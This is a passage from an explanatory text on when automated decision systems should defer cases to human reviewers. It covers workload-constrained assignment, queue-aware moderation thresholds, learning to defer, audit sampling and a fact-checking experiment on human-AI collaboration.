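So far we have assumed that any reviewer could take any case. Real teams include specialists, and each reviewer can handle only so many cases a day. Suppose that Ana would decide case 1 correctly 95% of the time and case 2 90% of the time, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If the system sends case 1 to the better reviewer as soon as it arrives, Ana takes it and Ben is left with case 2. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55, compared with 1.80 if Ben takes case 1 and Ana takes case 2.

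*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of joint assignment on fraud alerts. It used a public set of one million artificial bank account applications generated from real ones; 1.1% of the artificial applications were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and each of these went either to one of nine simulated fraud analysts or to a second model. A single model of the whole team estimated who would be right about each application. It was trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with only one analyst's decision for each application. An optimisation program then assigned each batch of alerts within everyone's individual workload limit.

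The researchers varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two errors, which gave six scenarios with 25 variations each. In one scenario, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost 0.057 times as much as missing a fraud. Counting a missed fraud as 1, the errors on 100 alerts then cost:

| Policy | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 |
| Let the second model decide alone | 4.58 |
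| Assign alerts at random | 4.0 |
| Send each alert to the analyst most likely to be right, or the next best if that one is full | 3.63 |
| Assign the whole batch together | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues report that the cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average. Joint assignment was significantly better than the one-at-a-time method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where there were few alerts and wrongful rejections cost very little, it did no better than random assignment. In that scenario, the model of the analysts could not predict who would be right.

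These results address who should get which alert, but not how many alerts people should see. The experiment gave each analyst about a tenth of the alerts and the software another tenth, regardless of their merits, and it did not count the cost of the analysts' time. The analysts' mistakes also followed a formula based on the details of each application, so they may have been easier to predict than real people's mistakes.

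Joint assignment can also lead an employer to penalize its best analyst. If that analyst always gets the hardest alerts, their measured accuracy will fall, and the employer may not adjust for difficulty. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

Shadow prices solve the assignment problem without a fresh search through every combination. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when each person or model must handle a fixed share of cases, the best policy gives each one a price, λ, and sends every case to whoever has the highest value of

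expected accuracy − λ.

In the example, each reviewer gets the right case if the deduction for using Ana's time is between 5 and 30 percentage points larger than the deduction for using Ben's. With one person and one model, the rule gives the person the cases where their advantage over the model is largest, which may not be the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. The proof assumes that all cases take the same time to review. If review times differ, the deduction has to be applied per minute.

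Nobody knows in advance the right penalty for sending a case to a given person or model, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running count. If a person should receive 10% of cases, each case sent to that person adds 0.9 to the count, and each case sent elsewhere subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. In the experiments the penalty was half the count, so each case sent to the person raised it by 45 percentage points of accuracy, and each case sent elsewhere lowered it by up to 5. The system learned at the same time how accurate each person or model was on different kinds of case.

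The researchers compared this method with assigning cases at random in the same proportions, using data that included medical images, bank marketing records, exam questions for language models, and noisy photographs shared between a human annotator and an image classifier. The method made fewer errors than random assignment on every data set and for every division of the work they tested. On 2,000 medical images shared equally between two classifiers trained at different hospitals, its error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark based on prior analysis of both classifiers' results.

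However, the combination did not always beat its better member, because the fixed shares force some cases onto the weaker one. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the method can fall short of the best policy, but at the setting used in the experiments, the method could still lose up to half a correct answer per case, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Collecting 100 cases and assigning them together reduced errors a little further but made every case wait.

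### Why fixed thresholds fail when cases have to wait

When cases must wait for review, each case sent to reviewers takes up their time and delays every case behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, modeled a moderation team in which this delay depends on the system's own decisions.

The model divides time into short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. Every post belongs to one of K types, defined by what the software can detect, such as a video or a text that contains a certain word. The platform knows how harmful posts of each type tend to be, but only a reviewer can find out how harmful a particular post is. People keep seeing a post for ℓ periods, its lifetime, unless the platform removes it sooner.

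When a post arrives, the platform leaves it up or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss for its type. Suppose a post of that type is a violation with probability p. If leaving up a violation causes a loss of a per period and wrongly removing a post causes a loss of b per period, the expected loss per period is r = min(ap, b(1−p)). Without review, the platform expects to lose rℓ over the post's lifetime of ℓ periods. A review after d periods reduces this to rd, because the reviewer corrects any mistake. A review after the post's lifetime has ended saves nothing.

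The number of reviewers on duty, N, can change from one period to the next. Each type of post has its own service rate, μ, because a video takes longer to review than a line of text. In each period the team works on one post and finishes it with probability Nμ.

Reviewing no posts and reviewing every post can both be worse than reviewing some of them. In a simple case, one post arrives every period, all posts are of one type, and the team finishes a review every two periods on average. If the team promptly reviews half of the posts, the platform loses rℓ/2 per period on the other half. Under full automation, it loses rℓ. If every post goes to the team, the queue grows by one post every two periods, and eventually posts wait longer than their lifetime. The reviewers then see only posts that nobody else sees any more, so the platform again loses rℓ per period while also paying the team.

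Many platforms send a post to human review when its expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This rule can send reviewers too many posts or too few. During a surge, more posts fall between the thresholds than the team can handle, and the queue grows as it does when every post goes to review. In a quiet hour, reviewers sit idle while the software makes avoidable mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds. In the worst case, every post that arrives is of a type the thresholds exclude, so the software decides all of them, as it would under full automation.

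Lykouris and Weng also object to using a type's average harm to choose which posts people review, because the average hides how much posts of that type differ. A type that is harmful on average may include some valuable posts, and reviewing those could save more than reviewing trivial borderline ones, which the measure r captures.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the loss it avoids outweighs the estimated cost of the delay it adds. If Q posts of the same type are already waiting, the rule admits another when

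rℓ / √(Kℓ_max) ≥ Q,

where ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any type. The left side is the loss without review, scaled down, and the right side stands for the added delay. As the queue gets longer, only posts with more at stake can join it. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the largest product of service rate and queue length, μQ, and takes its oldest post. In the mathematics, the queue length serves as a shadow price that rises and falls with the workload, so nobody has to forecast how many posts or reviewers there will be.

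The researchers measure a policy by its regret, which is its average loss per period minus that of a benchmark. The benchmark knows all arrivals and staffing in advance and reviews posts without delay, but it can't admit more posts than the team could handle within each window of w periods. For full automation or full review, the regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime, written Ω(ℓ_max). For the new rule it is at most of order

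w√(Kℓ_max) + K.

If lifetimes became 100 times longer, the regret could grow 100-fold under the simple policies but only about tenfold under the rule. Lykouris and Weng also prove that in some settings any fixed, non-random policy has a regret of at least √ℓ_max/6, so no such policy could improve on square-root growth in general.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, an average of 40 borderline posts and 20 mostly harmless ones arrived every 100 periods. The team could finish 45 reviews per 100 periods for 4,000 periods, then 10 per 100 for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeated. With a lifetime of 500 periods, the rule is to admit a borderline post when at most five other posts are waiting, and a mostly harmless one when at most one other post is.

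Always reviewing borderline posts overloads the team here, because 40 such posts arrive per 100 periods and the team can finish only 38 reviews on average. The backlog grows by about 100 posts per cycle and reaches roughly 10,000 by the end. Another policy based the number of posts it admitted for review on current staffing and expected arrivals but ignored the actual queue. It also did much worse than the new rule, probably because it planned to use all of the reviewers' time, leaving none to clear a backlog after an unlucky run of arrivals.

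The new rule's regret stayed near zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the other policies' regret generally grew in line with the lifetime. The simulation used the weakest benchmark, w = 1, in which reviewers must review each post in the period it arrives and can't save any for when more reviewers are available. Low regret is easier to achieve against this benchmark than against a stronger one, but the comparison with the other policies still holds.

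The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows each post's lifetime, and that a post does the same harm in every period. Posts probably get most of their views early, so a late review prevents even less harm than the model implies. One could account for reviewers' mistakes by replacing r with the smaller loss that an imperfect review removes, but the guarantees have not been proved for that version.

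### Reviews that teach the system

A review also labels the post as breaking the rules or not, and the software can learn from that label. If the system doesn't yet have a reliable estimate of how harmful a type of post is, the label may be far more valuable than correcting one mistake.

Lykouris and Weng illustrate this with texts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system starts with no information about videos. It uses a common machine-learning approach: assume that an unfamiliar option is as valuable as the evidence allows, and try it. In their simulation, texts stayed visible for 10,000 periods and videos for 1,000. Even on the most favourable assumption about videos, reviewing a text seemed more valuable because it would be visible for longer. The queue of texts was always longer, so the team reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods. Without any labels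 for videos, the system left them all up.

In the simulation, using 100 reviews on videos instead of texts would have saved around 34 million units of harm and given up at most 500,000. Reviewing a text saves at most 5,000 units, half a unit in each of 10,000 periods. About 38,000 videos arrived, and knowing that videos are usually harmful saves about 900 units on every later video, because removing them all loses 0.05 units per period and leaving them up loses 0.95.

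The improved method adds a second queue for posts whose type the system can't yet classify with confidence. This queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. The limit keeps learning from taking up all the reviewers' time, and a type stops qualifying once the system has enough labels for it. The queue serves a similar purpose to an audit sample, but it selects posts by how much the system still has to learn. In the simulation, the method soon identified videos as harmful. Its regret over T periods is of order √(Kℓ_max) + Kℓ_max/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the window length. The second term is the regret from learning, which shrinks as T grows.

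A real platform has too many types of posts to keep a queue for each. A third version of the method therefore groups posts that take about the same time to review and uses shared features to estimate their harm. Its worst-case regret grows as ℓ_max to the power of 2/3, somewhat faster than a square root, but no longer depends on the number of types.

### Adding the price of the review

Lykouris and Weng count the harm done by posts but not the cost of the reviews. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include both. In their model, a language model answers questions and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to an expert, who is always right. It should send the question only if

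expected cost of a wrong answer > review cost + expected cost of added congestion.

In the main experiments a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The expert finished a question in 35% of rounds. If questions never had to wait, the system should send on every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With a queue, the cut-off is lower. It is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no more questions can arrive:

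| Questions already waiting | Send the question if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

When six questions are waiting, the system should accept an answer that is probably wrong, because the delay from asking one more question would do more harm than the likely error. For earlier rounds, the method works backwards from the last round and includes the effect on questions still to come.

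The language model's reliability is unknown at first. The system runs each question through the model 20 times and treats the share of matching answers as a confidence level, but it can learn how often answers at each level are right only from questions that experts have finished. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. With the plain average, a few lucky answers at some confidence level could lead the system to stop sending such questions to experts, and it would then never get the labels that would correct the estimate.

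Regret here is the total extra loss over T rounds compared with the best policy that has the same queue and is given the model's accuracy. With K confidence levels, it grows no faster than K log T / γ if the accuracy at every level is at least γ away from the cut-offs. In the worst case, it grows roughly as √(KT). Either way, the extra loss per question approaches zero over time. Lykouris and Weng's measure can't approach zero in general, because their benchmark assumes no wait for reviews.

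The researchers simulated 100,000 questions per run, drawn from two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, and repeated each test 100 times. Two small Qwen models supplied the answers. A slightly less cautious version of the researchers' method had the lowest regret for both models on all three question sets. Accounting for the queue generally made a large difference when experts were slow, but none when they could answer every question before the next one arrived.

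A simpler policy also took the queue into account but treated the share of matching answers as the true chance of being right. It often did nearly as well on the mathematics problems as learning the accuracy from experts, but its regret on the medical questions was 20 to 65 times that of the best method. The share of matching answers was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers matched, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one.

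## How can a system tell which cases a person would decide better?

In Saketos and colleagues' simulations, the experts were always right, so the system only had to estimate how likely the language model was to be wrong. Real reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer on each of two posts, and a reviewer would be right 95% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. A rule based on the model's confidence treats the posts alike, but only the first is worth deferring. The table adds a third post and assumes that either kind of error costs $10 and a review costs $0.50.

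| Chance the model is right | Chance the reviewer is right | Expected loss without review | Expected loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 60% | 60% | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| 85% | 99% | $1.50 | $0.60 |

The third post is worth reviewing even though the model is fairly sure of it. A platform that started with the posts its model was least sure of would reach it last. When one of the two errors is worse than the other, the earlier formulas for the deferral band still work as long as α and β are the reviewer's error rates on similar posts, which are hard to estimate.

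### Learning to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to make this comparison. The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a person should answer. Training aims to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − r) × (model's loss) + r × (reviewer's loss + c),

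where r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, whoever gives it, the best rule is to defer when

chance the reviewer is right − c > chance the model is right.

If an error costs $10 and a review costs 50 cents, c is 0.05. The post with the 95% reviewer passes the test, because 0.90 is more than 0.60, and the post with the 60% reviewer fails it. If reviewers never err, the test is the same as Chow's rule.

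A computer can't easily learn the rule by counting mistakes, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat deferral as one more possible answer. Each training example consists of a case, the correct label and the reviewer's decision. The training loss falls as the system puts more weight on the correct label or, if the reviewer was right, on deferral. Suppose reviews are free and the reviewer is right with probability q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a label with probability η gets a weight of η/(1+q), and deferral gets q/(1+q). For the post with the 95% reviewer, the two labels get 0.31 and 0.21 and deferral gets 0.49, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss always leads to the best rule.

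Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases that people handle badly. In 200 simulated data sets, the reviewer did well on one group of cases and the classifier could only draw a straight boundary between labels. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the classifier alone and adding deferral afterwards. The advantage depended on the amount of data. In sorting photographs into ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who knew five classes perfectly and guessed at the rest, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy with 2,000 training images, against 62.3% for the separate method. With the full training set and a range of simulated reviewers, the average difference was about one point.

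### Adding deferral to a finished model

Many organisations can't retrain their model, because it is too large or belongs to another company. They can instead collect a sample of cases with correct answers and reviewers' decisions, and use it to estimate how likely the model and a reviewer are each to be right about a new case. The system then sends a case to a reviewer if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the review cost.

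Raghu and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, which divided eye images between doctors and an algorithm. They trained one extra neural network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict where doctors would disagree, then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. Doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of images. Even so, ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone gave better results than either full automation or doctors working alone, and using the extra networks improved results further. The networks also increased the share of images that could be automated without error, from 35% using uncertainty alone to 44%. The gain was much larger when the researchers ranked images by actual error rates, which nobody would know in practice. Better predictions of who will be wrong might therefore help more than a slightly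 better diagnostic model.

Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with this simpler method in a hate speech experiment. They used simulated reviewers and 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In one version, the reviewer gave the correct label 75% of the time for tweets in African-American English and 90% of the time for other tweets, and otherwise guessed. The classifier alone was right on 89.5% of tweets. Comparing the two confidence estimates raised this to 92.4%, and joint training raised it to 92.9%. A system that knew the reviewer's true accuracy reached 93.2%, so a more elaborate method could have added little.

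The accuracy figures hid a disparity, however. The classifier alone wrongly flagged acceptable tweets in African-American English more often than other acceptable tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, the gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the classifier and the reviewer by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 44.9 points. This can happen if the system sends the reviewer most of the classifier's mistakes that affect one group and keeps most of those that affect the other.

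If reviewers are equally accurate on every case, a system doesn't need to model them, because ranking cases by how much better the reviewer would do than the model gives the same order as ranking them by the model's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies conditions in which several methods of adding deferral to a trained model may do no better than a plain confidence threshold. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note that plain thresholds can fail when the experts are specialised or the data have changed. Their method scores each case based on how well the model and the expert each do on similar cases. An organisation can then change its deferral rate by moving a threshold, without retraining.

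When reviewers specialise, it also matters which one gets the case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test on photographs from ten classes, with three simulated experts who each knew four of the classes. The learned method sent images to substantially more accurate experts than a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the model's confidence was below 50%.

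### Reviewers who tire or lean one way

One flaw in the 2020 method is that it can imply the reviewer has a more than 100% chance of being right. If the deferral weight described above is s, the implied chance is s/(1−s), and nothing in the training keeps s below one half. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lists later work on this miscalibration, as well as on scarce data about experts, teams of several experts, and experts the system has never seen before.

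Most of this work still assumes that a reviewer's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If moderators tired in the same way, α would rise from about 17% to 28%. With the earlier costs of $10, $4 and $0.50 and a β of 10%, the deferral band would shrink from 0.12–0.65 to 0.16–0.61, so some posts would be worth deferring in the early morning but not in the late morning.

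Mou and colleagues propose a method that bases each deferral partly on the reviewer's recent record. The system can update that record only when it defers a case and someone later checks the result. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method was more accurate than standard learning to defer. The reviewers were again simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators.

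A reviewer who errs in a predictable way can be more useful than their accuracy suggests. If a claims adjuster always estimates repair costs 20% too high, an insurer can divide each estimate by 1.2. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns such corrections for numerical answers while also learning which experts are worth their fee. An expert can look too expensive while the correction is still poor, and if the system then stops asking, it gets no more data to improve the correction. The system therefore favours experts who might still prove useful. On four test sequences, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

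### Uncertainty that a closer look can remove

A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty) or because its information doesn't settle the answer (aleatoric uncertainty). More training data helps only with the first. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the difference with two clusters of cases. In one, a model could learn the complicated boundary between the labels from enough examples. In the other, the model could not separate the labels even with unlimited data, but the expert has information that the model lacks.

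The table gives invented chances of a correct decision for two insurance claims.

| Claim | Model now | Model with more training data | Reviewer reading the same file | Reviewer who phones the vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type of surgery, complete file | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Receipt with an unreadable date | 60% | 60% | 60% | 95% |

For now, an insurer should have people review the surgery claims and use their decisions as training data so that it can automate these claims later. Only a phone call helps with the unreadable receipts, and it will still be necessary after the model improves. The model's confidence is 60% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which kind of review is needed. To find out, the insurer could retrain the model on more data and see which errors disappear. It could also have some reviewers work from only the file the model received.

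A person can review part of a case instead of all of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested partial review on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2019 and 2021. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. A selection rule then chose which aspects would also get a human assessment, and a statistical model used all the scores to predict the average overall score the paper's reviewers gave.

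If scores combine linearly, the value of asking about one aspect is proportional to

(effect on the overall score × variation in human judgments that the AI's scores don't explain)².

Suppose human judgments of rigour typically differ by 0.2 from what the AI's scores predict, and judgments of clarity differ by 0.3. If a one-unit change in rigour moves the overall score by 3 points and a one-unit change in clarity moves it by 1, these differences typically change the overall score by 0.6 points for rigour and 0.3 for clarity. The human should therefore assess rigour, even though the AI is less reliable on clarity. The experiment supported this reasoning, since choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most gave worse predictions.

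With the AI's scores alone, predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding one well-chosen human assessment reduced the error to below 0.55. With two or three of the ten human assessments, predictions based on two GPT models matched those based on all ten without AI. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, this took four or five. A rule that chose the same aspects for every paper did better than one that adapted to each paper, probably because there were too few papers to learn the more complicated rule.

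Nobody asked the reviewers about single aspects. Another language model extracted their assessments from finished reviews, and the target was the score that the same reviewers had given. The result therefore does not mean that reviewers could do only 20–30% of the work. A reviewer who judges just a paper's rigour must still read most of it.

### Confident errors

Deferral can't correct an error if the system's confidence in its answer is high and the estimate of its accuracy is wrong too. Suppose a new slang term for a drug appears, and the model gives posts that use it a 2% chance of breaking the rules when 40% of them do. Leaving such a post up costs $4.00 on average, and a reviewer with 10% error rates would reduce that to $1.14, including the cost of review. But the posts never reach a reviewer, so the system never gets the labels that would expose the mistake.

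Poor calibration causes some of these errors. Raghu and colleagues could not use their network's raw scores as probabilities of error, so they had to derive new ones from how it ranked the images. Sayin and colleagues found that when people take over the cases a model is unsure about, a poorly calibrated complex model can be worth less than a simple, decades-old one that is easier to calibrate. A score calibrated on last year's posts may also no longer be calibrated on this year's. In Sayin and colleagues' experiments, standard measures of quality became even less reliable guides to a model's value when the data differed from the training data.

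Some commercial language model services don't reveal the probabilities behind an answer, so a company has to ask the model how confident it is or put the same question to it repeatedly. Stated ratings did better than internal probabilities in the content moderation test described earlier. Repeating the question, however, doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On Saketos and colleagues' medical questions, with a review cost of 0.25 and no queue, only 21% of the larger model's unanimous answers are wrong, so they should stand. For the smaller model the figure is 32%, so its unanimous answers should go to an expert, although a system that took unanimity as certainty would accept them.

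The remedy in each case is to compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes and correct for the difference. In the peer review study, for example, GPT-5-mini's overall scores for papers were off by 1.9 points on average when it gave them directly, compared with about 0.7 for a statistical model fitted to its scores on the ten aspects. Such corrections depend on past outcomes, so they don't help with a kind of case that no one has checked.

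### What an audit sample can detect

To find confident errors, someone has to review cases that the system would not defer. Suppose a platform picks 2,000 automatically decided posts at random and finds 10 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.92%. If the 2,000 posts came from the 940,000 low-scoring posts in the earlier monthly programme, that interval corresponds to about 2,300 to 8,600 violating posts left up each month.

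That range is wide, but narrow enough for some decisions. With 10% reviewer error rates, a post is worth reviewing only if its chance of breaking the rules is at least 9.6%. Even the top of the interval is far below that, so the platform should not start reviewing the whole group. Even if the platform found no errors, the system's true error rate could still be as high as 0.18%. The platform would need about four times as many posts to halve the width of the interval.

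A sample of this size is much worse at detecting change. If the next month's sample contained 20 errors, the rate might have doubled, but the difference could plausibly be chance. The sample can also miss a small group of posts with a high error rate. If 1% of the automated posts are in a dialect that the model misreads, and 20% of those break the rules, the sample would contain about 20 posts in the dialect, with around four errors. That gives an interval of about 6% to 44%, which is too wide to show whether such posts are worth reviewing. If an extra sample of 200 posts in the dialect contained 40 errors, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%, and the platform should then defer such posts to human reviewers.

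The auditors also have to be far more accurate than ordinary reviewers. Reviewers with 10% error rates would flag about nine of the 10 violating posts, but they would also flag 199 of the 1,990 acceptable ones. The platform would conclude that its software was wrong on 10% of posts instead of 0.5%. It could send all 208 flagged posts to the $6 investigation from the previous section, which is always correct, but the audit would then cost about $2,250, more than twice the $1,000 for the ordinary reviews.

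### Testing a deferral system in use

An audit sample measures errors among the cases that the software decides. The organisation also needs to know whether people make better decisions than the software would on the cases it defers to them. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) treats this as a causal question, like the effect of a drug on the patients who take it.

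If the software also records what it would have decided on the deferred cases, an evaluator can measure the effect of deferral by subtracting the software's accuracy on those cases from the reviewers' accuracy. Multiplying this effect by the deferral rate gives the change in the whole system's accuracy. For example, if a system defers 10% of cases and its overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, the reviewers were 20 points more accurate than the software on the deferred cases. Both calculations need correct answers that don't come from the reviewers being tested. If the platform counts a reviewer's verdicts as the truth, that reviewer will score 100% however bad the verdicts are.

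Sometimes the software's answers for the deferred cases are unavailable, for example because its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Cases that barely qualified for review should be much like cases that barely missed it, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold is probably due to the reviewers. The method estimates the effect of review only for cases near the threshold. It also assumes that neither the reviewers' accuracy nor the software's would jump there for some other reason. Data can refute this assumption but can't confirm it.

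Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods, which choose the cases to pass to a person, on one artificial and four real data sets. When the best system for hate speech deferred 10% of tweets, accuracy on those tweets rose by 29.5 points. When it deferred every tweet, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. People were barely better than the software on average but much better on the tweets the system chose for them. On images of galaxies, the estimated improvement at the 10% deferral rate was 9.6 points, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the hundreds of comparisons in the study. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for these images, although the sample may have been too small to show a benefit.

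The effect at the threshold can also show whether to defer more cases or fewer. Palomba and colleagues consider only accuracy, so their best threshold is where the effect is zero. If reviews cost money, the organisation should stop deferring cases earlier, where the effect equals c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For a platform with $10 errors and 50-cent reviews, that is an improvement of 5 percentage points. The platform should defer more cases if people still improve accuracy at the threshold by 12 points, and fewer if they improve it by only 2.

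The calculation assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the decision on another. That isn't true when reviewers are tired or have a long queue, so a platform should measure the effect again after lowering its threshold.

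## Do people improve the decisions that are passed to them?

Most of the reviewers in the experiments described so far were simulated, and their accuracy did not depend on the software's output. Real people may trust the software too much or too little, and they may try less hard when its answer seems certain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured these effects in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), and in August 2026 they extended the analysis to a newer model.

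### The fact-checking experiment

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each screen showed a statement, an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search. Participants moved a slider to give their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They then saw the correct answer. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities gave a better chance of winning $20. Participants knew that about 65% of the statements were true.

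The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and scored the statement by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two words. They calibrated the scores using the known answers, so a score x is the probability that a statement is true. Software that picks the more likely answer is therefore right with probability max(x, 1−x).

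In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each. The aim was to estimate V(x), the share of correct answers people give when they see the score x. A person should decide a statement if

V(x) > max(x, 1−x).

When the AI's score was 0.50, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the AI. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI was more accurate. If reviews cost nothing, decisions should therefore go to people when the score is between 0.33 and 0.69. The overall averages don't show this difference, since people with the AI's help were right on 73.5% of statements and the AI alone on 73.3%.

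V(x) can also predict how well other arrangements would work, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The second stage tested such predictions on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each of five policies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky originally planned four policies, as they report in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They chose the final five after seeing the first-stage results and updated the registered plan. The table adds full automation for comparison.

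| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software if confident, otherwise people | The AI's score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Software if confident, otherwise people | The share of deferred statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | The AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three scores (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
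| People | The share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Software | – | – | 73.3% | None |

Deferring only the uncertain statements to people was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every statement with the AI's help. It also took less than half the human time that deciding every statement did. People who decided every statement were slightly less accurate than the AI whose scores they could see.

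Showing people the AI's score on deferred statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A reviewer learns very little from a score near 50%. The version that hid the scores also used a fifth less human time, because its best thresholds deferred fewer statements.

The largest error in the predictions was 1.6 points, for people working without the AI. These people did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. Predictions based on unassisted people would have been much worse, because they would have implied 61% accuracy on statements the AI rated as probably false, while people who saw a low score got 73% of these right. An organisation that wants to estimate α and β should therefore test its reviewers with the same information they will have at work.

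### Overconfidence and reduced effort

When the AI's confidence was high, participants could have matched its accuracy by copying its answers, but they often overruled it because they were too sure of their own evidence. Among statements that participants in the first stage rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

Suppose that half of all statements are true, that the AI's score favours "true" by 4 to 1, and that a participant's own search favours "false" by 3 to 1. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 4 to 3, so the statement has a 57% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times its proper weight and their own evidence 1.6 times its proper weight. Weights work as powers of the odds, so the participant's odds become

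4^0.8 / 3^1.6 ≈ 0.52,

which is a probability of 34%. The participant answers "false", although "true" is the better answer.

When people decided everything with the AI's help, removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while giving the AI's evidence its full weight would have added only 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists by some of the same researchers found the opposite pattern, with weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own reading. In the example, a radiologist with those weights would also arrive at about 36% and choose the wrong answer, but because they trusted the AI too little. Advice to be less confident in their own judgment might help the fact-checkers, while the radiologists would need to learn how reliable the AI is.

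Participants also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one scored 50%. When people decided everything, showing them the scores reduced the share of statements for which they used outside sources from 69% to 63%. But this did little harm, as the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI scored below 25%.

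Selective automation limits the damage from both habits because people never see the cases where the AI is most confident. It left little room for improvement in this experiment, reaching 74.9%, while a statistical model that made the best use of both the AI's scores and people's answers would have reached 75.3%.

### What happens when the model improves

Agarwal and colleagues could combine V(x) with a newer model's scores without recruiting more participants, because V(x) describes people's behaviour. They did this for 5,000 statements using scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. All figures in the table are predictions, and the gains are calculated before rounding.

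| Model | Software alone | People decide everything with its help | Best division of cases | Deferral rate | Gain over software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% | 0.4 points |

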